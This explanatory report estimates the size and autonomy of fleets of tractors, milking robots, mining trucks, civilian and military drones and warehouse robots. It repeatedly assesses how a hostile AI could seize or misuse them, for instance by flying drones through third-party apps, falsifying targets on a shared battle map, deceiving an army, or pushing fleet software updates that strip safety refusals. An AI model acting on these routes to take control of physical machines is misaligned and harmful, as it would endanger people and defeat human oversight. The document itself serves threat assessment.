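Many tractors steer themselves with a driver aboard. The driver chooses a line across the field, and satellite guidance keeps the tractor within a few centimetres of it so that rows don't overlap. The driver still watches for obstacles and looks after the implement behind. The US Department of Agriculture found that 52% of midsize crop farms and 70% of large ones used automatic steering in 2023. American farms therefore probably have several hundred thousand such machines, and Chinese farms have bought several hundred thousand more. The world total is probably over a million, though this is a rough estimate.

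Driverless tractors are rare. There are probably between 1,000 and 3,000 worldwide, including driverless orchard sprayers. John Deere, the largest American maker, presented its second kit for driverless tractors in January 2025. Owners can add the kit to some recent models, and its 16 cameras cover all sides of the tractor. The farmer drives to the field, gets out and starts the work from a phone. If the cameras detect an obstacle, the tractor stops and alerts the farmer. Deere began with tillage, which breaks up the soil and needs no refills of seed or chemicals.

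Deere doesn't publish the number of kits in use. Its subsidiary GUSS had supplied more than 250 driverless orchard sprayers by August 2025, and one person can watch up to eight at once. Monarch, a Californian start-up, sold several hundred electric tractors as "driver-optional", but one of its dealers sued, alleging that they could not work autonomously. Crop-spraying drones are far more common than any of these vehicles.

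There are also few weeding robots. The Danish FarmDroid records where it plants each seed and later hoes everywhere else, so it doesn't have to recognise weeds. Carbon Robotics' LaserWeeder uses cameras to recognise weeds and lasers to burn them, but it needs a tractor to pull it, usually one with a driver. Each company's fleet is probably in the hundreds.

### Milking robots

A milking robot is a stall with an arm. A cow walks in when she wants to, usually for the feed, and a tag reader identifies her. The arm cleans her teats, finds them with a laser or camera and attaches the cups. Sensors check the milk, the cups come off and a gate opens. One robot milks about 60 cows, each two or three times a day.

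Dairy researchers put the number of milking robots in use at more than 35,000 in 2017, and makers sold 5,000 to 6,000 a year in the late 2010s. If sales continued at that rate, the total would be about 85,000, not counting retirements. Many of the older robots are probably out of use, so the estimate is 60,000 to 85,000.

Tse and colleagues (2018) surveyed 217 Canadian farms with milking robots. The farmers reported that milking work had fallen from 5.2 hours a day to 2, and the average number of employees from 2.5 to 2. People still fetch cows that don't come by themselves, replace worn parts and answer alarms at night. The robot's arm reaches only under a cow in the stall, so an AI that controlled it could stop the milking or spoil the milk, but could not put the machine to another use.

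### Using the machines elsewhere

A CiDi manager told Economic Daily that mines automated early because they are fairly closed, with clear routes and tasks, and because the work is dangerous and drivers are hard to recruit. The owner of private land can also keep strangers out, require every vehicle to carry a transmitter and close a road to survey it. A robotaxi company cannot do any of this in a city. Farmers have similar control over their fields, and a milking stall is simpler still because the cow comes to the robot.

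The machines lose these advantages when they leave the site. A mining truck on unfamiliar ground would have no map, no dispatch program and perhaps no radio link. Komatsu's 290-tonne trucks are also about nine metres wide and arrive at a mine in pieces. Chinese trucks are smaller, but they would still need somebody to prepare the new site and something to load them.

Driverless software is easier to move between sites than the trucks themselves. EACON has added its system to Komatsu trucks at an Australian gold mine, where six began working day shifts without safety drivers. Heidelberg Materials, which makes cement and other building materials, has ordered a similar system for more than 100 trucks at its sites, according to Mining Technology. Large construction sites could also adopt such systems. An AI that needed earth or rock in bulk might find these fleets very useful, provided people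 continued to drill, blast and load.

Tractors are much more versatile than haul trucks or milking robots. They can travel on ordinary roads, and a standard hitch and drive shaft let one tractor pull a trailer, run a pump or dig a trench. A person has to change the implement, and the maker may be able to disable the tractor remotely. But more than a million tractors already accept steering commands from software, and some recent models can work without a driver once fitted with a kit of cameras and computers.

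## Civilian drones

The United States, China and Europe together probably have between 10 and 15 million civilian drones. Most are small camera drones that rarely fly. According to China's aviation regulator, the country had more than two million registered drones in 2024, but never more than 26,000 in the air at once. Crop-spraying drones do far more physical work. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, says more than 600,000 of its crop-spraying drones are in use worldwide.

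### What the registers count

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 2026 | What the register counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, commercial | about 400,000 | 424,516 | about 457,000 (forecast for December) | Drones |
| United States, recreational | 392,359 | 323,079 | – | People |
| China | about 2.2 million | 3.29 million | 4.79 million (June) | Drones |
| Europe, 31 countries | about 2.0 million (November) | 2.51 million (November) | – | People and organisations |

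The US figures come from the 2026 drone forecast by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The Chinese figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figure for China comes from 每日经济新闻's *民航局：上半年，实名登记无人机总数突破478.8万架* (2026). The European figures come from Dronedesk's *European drone operators in numbers*, which republishes official data.

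An American business has to register every drone, but a hobbyist registers only once, however many drones they own, and doesn't have to register at all to fly one under 250 grams. The widely quoted US total of 837,513 "drones" in the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* therefore adds 371,334 hobbyists to about 466,000 aircraft. European countries also register the operator. Luxembourg's official guide, Guichet.lu's *Registering as a UAS operator*, states that the procedure does not cover the drones themselves.

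The FAA surveys owners to estimate the real fleet. American hobbyists operate about three drones each in the weight range that requires registration, or around 1.55 million in total. The FAA adds 885,000 drones under 250 grams, an estimate based on imports and an assumed life of three years. Including the commercial fleet and about 8,600 drones over 25 kilograms, the American total is almost 2.9 million. The hobby figure could be badly wrong, since the FAA's estimates range from 410,000 to 1.93 million.

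Registers also include drones that no longer fly. A commercial registration in the United States lasts three years, about as long as the average drone lasts, but many drones break within weeks or months. In the FAA's survey, 8% of American commercial operators and 41% of foreign ones had not flown in 2025.

China's drone register grew by 46% in the first half of 2026, while flight hours were only 8% higher than a year earlier. New rules probably explain much of the difference. Since May 1, buyers have had to register a new drone under their real name before it will work, and owners of older drones have 12 months to comply, according to Caixin Global (2025). The public security ministry also ran a six-month campaign against illegal flights from December 2025, which it credits with getting more owners to register. Many of the 1.5 million additions were probably drones people already owned.

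Europe has 2.5 million drones if each operator owns one, or about 7.5 million if operators own as many per person as American hobbyists do. Adding these figures to the American and Chinese totals gives the range of 10 to 15 million.

### Camera drones

There seems to be no reliable worldwide figure for yearly sales. Guangdong, the province where DJI is based, made 6.94 million civilian drones in 2024, according to *Service platform launched for low-altitude flights* (Qiu, 2025). That is three times as many as all of China had registered at the end of the year. Makers export many of their drones, and the total probably includes toys. The Drone Girl (2025) puts DJI's share of the world's civilian market at 70% to 80%.

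Camera drones are poorly suited to moving things. DJI's Mini 4 Pro weighs just under 250 grams, flies for up to 34 minutes and has no cargo attachment. The larger Matrice 400, which DJI makes for businesses, can fly for up to 59 minutes and carry 6 kilograms, but it can't fly that long with that load. In the FAA's survey, actual flights were shorter, at about 17 minutes for hobbyists and 24 for commercial pilots. Drones with small payloads can still do harm, since soldiers have adapted many cheap commercial drones to drop or carry explosives.

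### Crop-spraying drones

DJI put its worldwide total at 600,000 spraying drones at the end of 2025, in a company statement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency. DJI shipped more than 200,000 that year, and over 320,000 were working in China, according to Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025). A year earlier, DJI had given a total of about 400,000. The increase roughly equals the year's shipments, so DJI seems to subtract few or no retired machines. At that growth rate, the fleet would double in about 20 months. XAG, the other large Chinese maker, probably has a fleet of around 100,000.

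Before spraying, the operator maps the field, either by flying a camera over it or by walking its edge with a satellite receiver. The operator marks trees and power lines and sets the height, the dose and the distance between passes. Software then draws parallel lines across the field. The drone takes off, follows the lines to within a few centimetres and uses radar to keep a constant height above the crop. When the tank or battery runs low, it flies back to the operator, who refills the tank and swaps the battery. It then continues from where it stopped. The biggest models carry up to 100 litres, but a full load may last only about ten minutes, so somebody has to stay beside the field all day.

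In one county of north-eastern China, each drone sprays 20 to 33 hectares a day, 20 to 30 times what a person can spray by hand, according to a local official quoted in *How drones are reshaping China's low-altitude economy* (杨, 2026). At that rate, all 600,000 DJI drones could together spray 12 to 20 million hectares in a day, more than all of Germany's arable land.

DJI also counts more than 600,000 trained operators, about one for each drone. Farmers are therefore using these drones to make workers much faster rather than to replace them. An AI that took over a spraying drone could empty one tank in the wrong place, but it would then need a person to refill it.

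The United States has few large spraying drones. Owners registered 592 new ones in 2025, down from 1,432 in 2024. Registrations of other drones over 25 kilograms tripled to 4,161.

### Delivery drones

The American company Zipline had made about two million drone deliveries by January 2026. Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company, had made about 750,000. The Chinese delivery company Meituan had completed more than 450,000 by the end of 2024. The city of Shenzhen had 310 drone delivery routes and more than 1,200 take-off and landing sites in February 2026, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

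Delivery drone fleets are still small. Zipline took 21 months to go from one million deliveries to two million, an average of about 1,600 a day, or 3% of the number of rides Waymo's cars give in California each day. If each aircraft made ten deliveries a day, 160 aircraft could handle that volume. Companies publicize their delivery totals more often than their fleet sizes, but the delivery drones in regular service worldwide probably number in the low thousands at most.

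Wing's standard aircraft carries a little over a kilogram, and Zipline's newer model about 3.6 kilograms. Both hover above the address and lower the parcel on a line, so unlike driverless delivery vans, they don't need anyone to unload them. Meituan's drones usually fly between fixed stations. Because each aircraft flies itself, one pilot at a screen can oversee a dozen or more, and most of the remaining work is on the ground. A shop worker still packs each order and attaches it to the drone or puts it in a loading device, and technicians inspect the aircraft and replace worn parts.

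Much larger cargo drones are in trials. ChinaTechNews' *Drone Surge Across China Expands From Heavy Cargo Aircraft to Mountain Power* (2026) describes tests of the Changying-8, which can carry 3.5 tonnes, fly more than 3,000 kilometres and use a 200-metre runway. In the tests it dropped pallets by parachute from 300 metres. It could supply places with no airport or ground crew, but people or other machines would have to load it.

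### Drones that live in docks

The civilian drones closest to unattended operation are kept in docks, weatherproof boxes with a landing pad, a charger and an internet connection. At a set time, or when an alarm goes off, the lid opens and the drone flies a stored route. It photographs power lines, pipelines, building sites or solar panels, then lands using a marker on the pad and recharges. Software uploads the pictures and checks them for faults. The operator may be hundreds of kilometres away, and no one has to visit until the dock needs cleaning or the drone needs new propellers or a battery, usually after some months.

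Cities and large companies can now afford automatic drone docks. The Chinese company Geovis sells a kit with DJI Matrice 400 drones, automatic docks, a cloud control system and lockers that release supplies from the air, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Standardizes Low-Altitude Infrastructure as Wuhu Air Show Drives Drone Exports* (2026). The kit costs 699,000 yuan (about $100,000), or 499,000 yuan for resellers, including five days of on-site setup and training. Once installed, the system can find a problem and send supplies to it, but a person has to restock the lockers.

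The registers do not separate docked drones from others. In Europe, flights out of the operator's sight usually need special permission, which few operators have. According to Dronedesk, Europe's 2.5 million registered operators held 4,226 active authorisations in November 2025 and had filed 6,628 declarations for standard types of higher-risk flight. Even if each belonged to a different operator, fewer than one operator in 200 would have one. But some permit holders may have hundreds of docks, and many of the permits are for other kinds of flight.

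### How a command reaches a drone

| Link | How it works | Can somebody far away use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Handset | The pilot's controller sends radio signals to the drone, usually over a few kilometres | Only through a phone or computer connected to the handset |
| Mobile network | The drone carries a modem, like a phone | Yes, wherever there is coverage |
| Satellite | The drone carries a satellite terminal; common only on large or expensive models | Yes |
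| Dock | The dock talks to the drone by radio and to the operator over the internet | Yes |
| Stored route | The drone follows a list of positions and needs no further instructions | Only to load or change the route |

Most camera drones are flown with a handset, which gives them some protection from distant intruders, so a count of these drones overstates how many such an intruder could take over. The protection is incomplete because the handset often contains a small computer or connects to the pilot's phone. DJI offers software kits that let other companies' apps fly some of its models. An AI running in such an app could fly the drone, but a person would first have to charge it, take it outside and switch it on.

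A drone can follow a stored route without a link to its operator. If it loses contact with its handset, it typically flies home, hovers or lands, but on many models the operator can set it to finish the route instead. Jamming the radio signal would not stop a drone set this way, although jamming its satellite navigation might.

New Chinese rules let central computers keep a drone on the ground. Drones must report their status during flight and block takeoff if their identification system fails, according to Sixth Tone. In June 2026, Europe's aviation safety agency proposed that drones with electronic identification should not take off until the owner has entered a valid registration number, according to DroneXL (2026). Neither measure lets anyone steer a drone remotely, but a fault or an intruder in the Chinese system might ground many drones at once.

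### Light shows

A single computer controlled more than 10,000 drones in Shenzhen in September 2024 and 15,947 in the Chinese city of Liuyang in October 2025, setting Guinness records both times. In 2024, Spain's regulator issued its first permit for up to 1,000 drones to fly together, according to Unmanned Airspace.

Most of the computing for a drone show happens before take-off. Designers draw the pictures, and software calculates a path for each drone that keeps it clear of the others. The crew loads the paths into the drones and sets them out in a grid. During the show, each drone follows its path using a shared clock and corrected satellite positions, while the computer monitors for faults and can order a landing. The drones usually don't need to detect each other or react to anything.

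This method depends on an open sky, a surveyed site and a plan that does not change. Drones can crash if the plan does not allow for a tree or a gust of wind. At a show in Orlando in December 2024, several drones collided and fell, and one seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The drones also carry only a lamp, fly for perhaps 15 minutes and need a crew to lay them out and charge them. Light shows are therefore strong evidence that one computer can direct thousands of aircraft, but they do little to show that it could send each one through a city on a different errand.

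### No-fly software

For about a decade, DJI's software stopped its drones from entering airports and other sensitive areas unless the pilot obtained an unlock code. DJI replaced most of these barriers with dismissible warnings based on official maps, in much of Europe in January 2024 and in the United States a year later. DJI argued that the pilot should be responsible for the flight and that American law had never required the barriers. A warning would not stop an AI that was sending the commands.

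The old flight restrictions were not secure either, since sellers offered ways to remove them. China is trying to preserve such restrictions by punishing people who break them, and its police campaign also covered their illegal removal. Since May 1, 2026, Beijing has banned people from buying, renting or flying consumer drones anywhere in the city.

### American restrictions on foreign drones

On December 22, 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of security risks. New foreign models generally can't get the approval they need to go on sale, though the commission exempted some that the Pentagon had vetted. Shops can still sell models approved earlier, and owners can still fly them.

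DJI is also on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support the Chinese military. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the listing, because the lower court had relied only on unclassified evidence (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). DJI stays on the list in the meantime (Tom's Hardware, *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*). The listing already bars the Pentagon from contracting with DJI, and from 2027 will also bar it from buying DJI products through other companies.

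US drone imports fell sharply before the December ban. The FAA's forecast says imports of drones between 250 grams and 25 kilograms fell from 155,000 in 2024 to about 42,000 in 2025, though another passage gives 85,500. Imports of lighter drones fell from 310,000 to 9,500. Americans registered about 126,000 new commercial drones in 2025, so they must have bought many from existing stock or American makers, unless the customs data missed many imports.

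The average price of an imported small drone rose from about $3,000 to $4,500. The FAA expects this to discourage hobbyists most, and forecasts that the hobby fleet will shrink until 2027 and then recover. American makers may fill part of the gap, but most still depend on China for batteries, motors, flight controllers and circuit boards. The restrictions will therefore probably slow the growth of the American fleet for several years, while leaving people with the millions of drones they already own until those wear out.

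## Military drones

Ukraine and Russia will make roughly 15 to 17 million military drones in 2026, if Ukrainian estimates for both countries are right. That is at least as many as all the civilian drones in the United States, China and Europe. Most are small FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. An FPV drone that carries explosives usually flies only once, so each army's stock on any given day is far smaller than its yearly output.

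### Why output tells more than stock

Factory robots last for years, so their stock is many times larger than a year's output. The stock of single-use drones depends on how long they are stored before use. On average, it equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days each is stored. A country that makes ten million drones a year receives about 27,000 a day, so it holds about 190,000 if each is stored for a week and about 820,000 if each is stored for a month.

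*Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) puts Ukraine's 2025 output at at least 4 million drones of all types. The defence minister expected the army to receive 3 million FPVs that year (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). In October 2025, the head of the army's electronic warfare directorate said Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day (DroneXL, 2025). Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, put FPV use at 4,000 to 5,000 a day on each side (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025, *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones*).

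| Ukraine, 2025 | Per day | Per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of all types made | about 11,000 | at least 4 million |
| Drones of all types used | about 9,000 | about 3.3 million |
| FPVs delivered | about 8,200 | 3 million |
| FPVs used | 4,000–5,000 | 1.5–1.8 million |

The second row includes reconnaissance and supply drones, which can fly many times. Ukraine probably had a few hundred thousand spare FPVs at most at the end of the year, although the last two rows imply more than a million. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, reported in October that a brigade used several hundred FPVs a month and needed about 2,500, a shortage that would be unlikely if the army had a million to spare. The difference probably arose because use rose during the year and many drones broke or went to training without being counted as used.

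Even drones meant to return don't last long. Ukraine says it shot down 24,000 Russian copter drones in one month (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*).

### Small drones

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024. In January 2026 it planned to make 7 million that year. By July, President Volodymyr Zelensky was claiming a rate of 10 million a year and a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting other types (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026).

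Procurement figures roughly support these claims. The defence ministry's purchasing agency supplied 2.4 million FPVs in 2025. In October 2026 the ministry reported that the agency's drone deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period a year earlier (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). If FPV deliveries grew at that rate all year, they would reach about 9 million. But all these figures come from the Ukrainian side, which wants to impress its allies and its enemy.

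Most figures for Russia also come from Ukraine, which has an interest in emphasising the threat when it asks for aid. Ukraine's intelligence service expects Russia to make 7.3 million FPVs in 2026, and its General Staff says this will be about 3 million more than in 2025. Reported use is much lower than planned output, as it was for Ukraine. Making 7.3 million a year would mean 20,000 a day, but Russia used 8,836 one-way drones in 24 hours in early December and more than 10,000 on one day in October (Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*).

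| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all drones | 2.2 million | at least 4 million | about 10 million | Ukrainian officials |
| Ukraine, FPVs only | about 1.2 million | about 3 million | 8–9 million | Defence minister; Firsov for 2026 |
| Russia, FPVs only | – | just over 4 million | 7.3 million planned | Ukrainian military and intelligence |
| United States, combat drones | – | about 100,000 | – | Bloomberg |
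| China | – | – | – | No official total |

Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024, so Russian output probably also at least doubled the following year.

Euromaidan Press cites a much smaller figure for the United States. The US Army alone was buying about 50,000 drones a year in late 2025, when its secretary told Reuters that it wanted at least a million within two or three years. China doesn't publish its military output. Press reports in late 2024 described an order for nearly a million one-way drones, but they are weak evidence because the order hasn't been officially confirmed. China's factories could probably make far more than that, given the size of its civilian drone industry.

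### Long-range attack drones

Long-range attack drones are small pilotless aeroplanes that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode at the target. The best-known type is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran. Russia was making about 30,000 one-way attack drones a year in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media (2025), a Ukrainian government outlet that cites The New York Times.

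Estimates of Russia's drone production for 2026 differ widely. Ukraine puts Russia's capacity at more than 36,000 Geran-type drones a year, according to vlasti.net's summary of a Politico report. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones for the year, according to *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). The larger figure may include decoys, which are cheap drones that Russia launches to distract air defences.

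Launch counts offer a partial check on the estimate of 36,000. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), an independent tally of both sides' claims, counts 6,421 Russian launches in November, equivalent to 77,000 a year. Ukraine also claims to have stopped more than 4,800 Shahed-type drones in October (Armed Forces of Ukraine, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*, 2026). That alone is a rate of almost 58,000 a year, so the estimate is probably too low or leaves out some types.

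Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, it would make about 110,000 a year, more than the American total for combat drones of every kind. The Ukrainian company Fire Point claims to make up to 200 a day at about $50,000 each (Militarnyi's *Fire Point Announces Production of 200 Drones per Day*).

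Russia claims to have shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, an average of 528 a day. Ukraine may have increased its output since August, but Russia also has an interest in exaggerating its successes, and its count may include decoys and smaller drones. Ukrinform's *«1000 дронів на день»* (2026) reports that Russia claimed 992 for June 18, so a single day's count is a poor guide to the usual rate.

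Russia also plans to expand drone production. Leaked documents from the state nuclear company Rosatom describe a carbon-fibre plant that could raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78% by 2029 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia's secret drone math*). Zelensky, citing other Russian documents, says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

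### Large aircraft, boats and ground robots

Large reusable drones are much rarer. The American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 can fly for about a day, carry missiles and return to a runway. Their makers have built several hundred of each. Including Chinese, Israeli and other models, the world's armed forces probably have a few thousand such aircraft. Crews can fly a Reaper by satellite from another continent, but staff at the airfield still have to fuel, arm and repair it.

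Sea drones are mostly small, fast, uncrewed boats. Ukraine has used them since 2022 to sink or damage Russian warships, and has armed some with missiles to attack aircraft. Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes production totals. The boats are larger and more expensive than FPV drones, and probably hundreds or low thousands are in service worldwide.

Better figures exist for ground robots, which are usually low wheeled or tracked vehicles about the size of a quad bike. Ukraine's army received nearly 15,000 in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. Its ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). At that rate, the number of missions doubles in a little over four months. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, because units earn points for each successful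 mission they log.

Most robot missions are simple supply runs. Russian drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots carry supplies in and wounded soldiers out. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. But if all 15,000 robots from 2025 were still working, they would have averaged only two missions each in October. Many are probably destroyed, broken or waiting for an operator.

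### How much the software does

Human pilots fly most small military drones from take-off to impact. The drone's electronics keep it stable, as in a civilian camera drone, but the pilot chooses the path and the target. Jamming can break the radio link between pilot and drone, and engineers have responded in several ways that affect how much the software controls.

- **Fibre-optic control** replaces the radio with a thin glass cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jamming cannot break this link. The pilot still does all the flying, so the cable adds no autonomy. It also makes the drone harder for an outside AI to take over, unless the AI can control the pilot's equipment.
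- **Automatic guidance in the last stretch** lets the pilot select an object on the screen. Software then follows that object in the camera images and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The person still chooses the target, but may be unable to cancel the attack.
- **Software for several drones** divides a task among a small group and coordinates their movements. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. The job took three people instead of nine.

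Many long-range drones follow a stored route to a fixed position, so they need no pilot after launch. They fly more independently than first-person-view (FPV) drones but usually don't select their own targets, because planners chose them hours earlier. Newer models may carry a camera and a live link that lets an operator take control near the end of the flight.

The clearest figures on AI guidance are from 2024 and 2025. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that Ukraine planned to buy about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of its total. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, enough for about 1% of the FPVs Ukraine received that year. Other companies sold similar kits, so the share with AI guidance was higher, probably a few per cent.

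The share has almost certainly grown since then, and could now be well above 10%. Most of that growth is probably in drones that follow a target a person has selected. Drones that find and attack targets by themselves are much less common. Activists who want to ban them say that armed forces have used them in some conflicts but have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their claim that deployment is limited is more credible because they have reason to stress the danger.

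Better software could reach existing drones quickly if they already have a camera and enough computing power. Many cheap FPVs lack a suitable computer and would need extra hardware. But armies use up their FPVs within weeks or months, and new models can replace most of the stock in that time. Ukraine has a large supply of combat video for training AI, and Britain has signed a deal for access to Ukraine's battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, according to Powers.

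### The shared map and the decision to strike

Ukraine's main battle-management software is Delta, a shared digital map. It shows what crews and sensors detect. Commanders use it to assign tasks, and units use it to upload evidence of their results. Firsov describes command posts with screens that constantly show who is moving and where. The American army has a similar system, Maven, which combines images and other intelligence and helps staff choose targets.

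Delta also affects which units receive equipment, because units earn points for logged missions and can spend them in an online weapons market. An AI with access to Delta would not gain control of most drones, because each still takes its commands from a pilot's handset or ground station. But it could change the points that decide which units receive more drones, or mark a false target, and crews used to acting on the map might not notice the error.

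Armed forces differ on when a person must approve the use of force. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require someone to approve each strike. Ukrainian officials have generally said that a person makes the final decision. China has proposed banning only weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch, so the ban wouldn't cover most current drones.

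The timing of human approval matters as much as the rule requiring it. A pilot manually steering an FPV drone can change course until the last moment. With automatic guidance, the pilot may decide well before impact, and with a long-range drone the decision may come hours before. An army could therefore truthfully say that a person approves every strike while its software controls a growing part of each attack.

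### Autonomous Warfare Command

Each American military service runs its own drone programmes, with its own budget and equipment. The Pentagon plans to bring these programmes together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. The command is meant to advance robotic and autonomous capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

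A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. Such a command needs approval from Congress, but the memo says that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation. The command will probably increase purchases and could lead the services to adopt common software, but it will not put every American drone under the control of one computer.

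### The Geneva decision

On November 21, 2026, a UN weapons conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" possible rules on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not decide whether they would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

The conference decides by consensus among the countries that have ratified its underlying convention, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook but failed. Even if the new talks produce a text on time, Ukraine and Russia could make tens of millions more drones before it takes effect. Rules on autonomous attack would also not cover most FPVs as people fly them now.

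### A fast-growing fleet that needs crews

Military drones are probably the fastest-growing large fleet built to use force. Ukraine's output has doubled every ten or eleven months since 2023. Robotaxis and humanoids have grown at a similar or faster pace, but they started from much smaller numbers and are not weapons. Drone makers have also found buyers for every increase in output during the war.

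Small drones need a lot of human help, so growth in output does not give software control of a working fleet. People bring each drone to the launch site, charge its battery, fit the explosives and set it up. Others fly it, watch for targets and repair the equipment. An FPV in a crate has no charged battery or warhead fitted, so an intruder who took over its software could do less with it than with a parked robotaxi.

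Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, one branch of its military, reported 710,564 missions from September to November 2026, including 435,700 strikes, according to h.ua's *СБС за три місяці виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій* (2026). The average strike reached 3.55 km beyond the front, although a few reached targets more than 2,500 km away. In the same three months, 82 of the branch's members died. The branch could carry out nearly 4,800 strikes a day because thousands of people were working near the front.

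Production is also spread across many companies. OSW counts 183 new Ukrainian aerospace companies in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Their drones use different parts and software, so no single maker can update them all as Tesla updates its cars. The supplier of a popular guidance kit or shared map could reach more of the fleet than any one drone maker.

The need for crews is a much smaller obstacle for an AI that works for an army, or that can deceive one, because the army already employs them. Ukraine and Russia train pilots, transport explosives and replace lost drones every day, so an AI that chose their targets would not have to do this itself. An AI acting against every army would have to find its own crews or rely on the far smaller number of armed drones that are already fuelled, loaded and connected.

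Software is reducing the number of pilots faster than the number of ground crew. Swarmer's system needs a smaller team, but it does not charge batteries or fit explosives. Ground robots can already carry supplies to the crews and launch some drones. An army without people would also need machines that could prepare thousands of drones a day under fire, but current ground robots are mostly remote-controlled carts.

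## Who can command a whole fleet at once

Two companies run about half of the world's robotaxis, and Amazon alone probably runs more than half of the mobile robots in warehouses. Factory robot arms belong to many thousands of separate plants. Recent failures have stopped a hundred or more robotaxis in one evening, but no intruder seems to have turned a large civilian fleet to a new purpose.

### The parts of a fleet-management platform

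Fleet-management platforms differ between companies, but most have these five parts.

| Part | Normal job | What someone in control of it could do | What the machine would usually refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | Chooses which machine does which job | Send machines to the wrong places, crowd them together or leave them idle | Jobs beyond its map, its strength or its stored skills |
| Traffic control | Reserves stretches of floor or road and sets who goes first | Jam the site, or send two machines to one spot | Driving into something its own sensors detect |
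| Monitoring | Collects positions, faults, battery levels and video | Watch the site, hide real faults or invent false ones | Nothing, because monitoring sends no commands |
| Software updates | Installs new programs | Change how every machine behaves | Files without a valid signature |
| Login and permissions | Controls which people and programs may use the other parts | Take over the other parts and lock out the staff | Nothing, because a stolen account looks like a real one |

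Software updates give the most power, because a new program can remove some of the refusals in the last column. How many depends on the machine. Many warehouse vehicles have a separate safety circuit that cuts power to the motors when a scanner detects a person too close, and an update sent over the network often can't change it. A robotaxi relies mostly on its driving software to avoid people, so an update could change how it does so.

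On-board safety systems also check only one movement at a time. A warehouse robot will stop before it hits a worker, but it cannot detect that 49 other robots have already parked in front of the same fire exit. Someone who controlled only task assignment could therefore do a lot of harm with commands that pass each machine's safety checks.

Companies can limit the damage from a stolen account by dividing permissions. They might let each account command only the machines in one city or one warehouse, and require two people to approve an update. They publish little about how they do this, so an outsider can't tell whether one stolen account would give control of a whole fleet or a small part of it.

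### DeepFleet

In an Amazon warehouse, a central coordinator gives each mobile robot its tasks. DeepFleet, an AI model that Amazon announced in 2025, forecasts the resulting traffic. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, treats the warehouse floor as a network of fixed locations. The model predicts whether each robot will next go forward, turn, load, unload or wait, and engineers repeat the prediction to forecast movement across the whole floor.

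Amazon's researchers built four versions of the model and trained them on records of robots' positions, goals and interactions. The most accurate version takes as input one robot at a time and its 30 nearest neighbours, and was trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data. The researchers tested it on seven days of records from seven floors they had left out of the training. Over 60 seconds, its predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres, and its estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%. A version that treated the floor as an image was off by 187% on congestion.

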